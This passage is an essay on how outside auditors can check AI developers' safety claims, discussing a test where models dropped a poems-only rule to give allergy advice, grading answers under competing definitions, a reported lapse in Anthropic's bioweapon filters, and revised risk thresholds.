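A bad rule is a serious problem for an audit that checks only whether a company followed its own rules. It is less of a problem when outsiders can read the answers, because a bad rule tends to produce odd verdicts. In one of OpenAI's tests in the 2025 exercise, the models were instructed to speak only in poems, and a user then described a friend having a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice, and so failed the test. OpenAI could tell from reading the conversations that the models had done the right thing.

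Outsiders can also bring their own evidence. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviour that OpenAI hadn't made a priority, and METR relied on its own tests when Anthropic's survey proved too weak. Neither was limited to what the developer had chosen to measure. But an auditor who replaces a developer's definition is still making a value judgement, so it is most useful to grade the same answers under both definitions. If accurate grading gives a rate of 3% under the developer's definition and 9% under the auditor's, readers know that the six-point gap comes from the definitions and can decide which they prefer.

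The developer also chooses where an auditor looks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that some of its filters had been missing for about 11 months, until April 2026. Outsiders who tested only the public service could have sent it thousands of dangerous requests and found the filters working. To find the gap, they would have needed a list of every place the company ran its models and the right to check that the list was complete.

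Thresholds are harder for an auditor to replace. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision may be an improvement, but an auditor should establish whether the company made it before or after seeing how its models performed. If a threshold has no number, two careful auditors with the same data may disagree about whether a model has crossed it, and more access won't resolve their disagreement.
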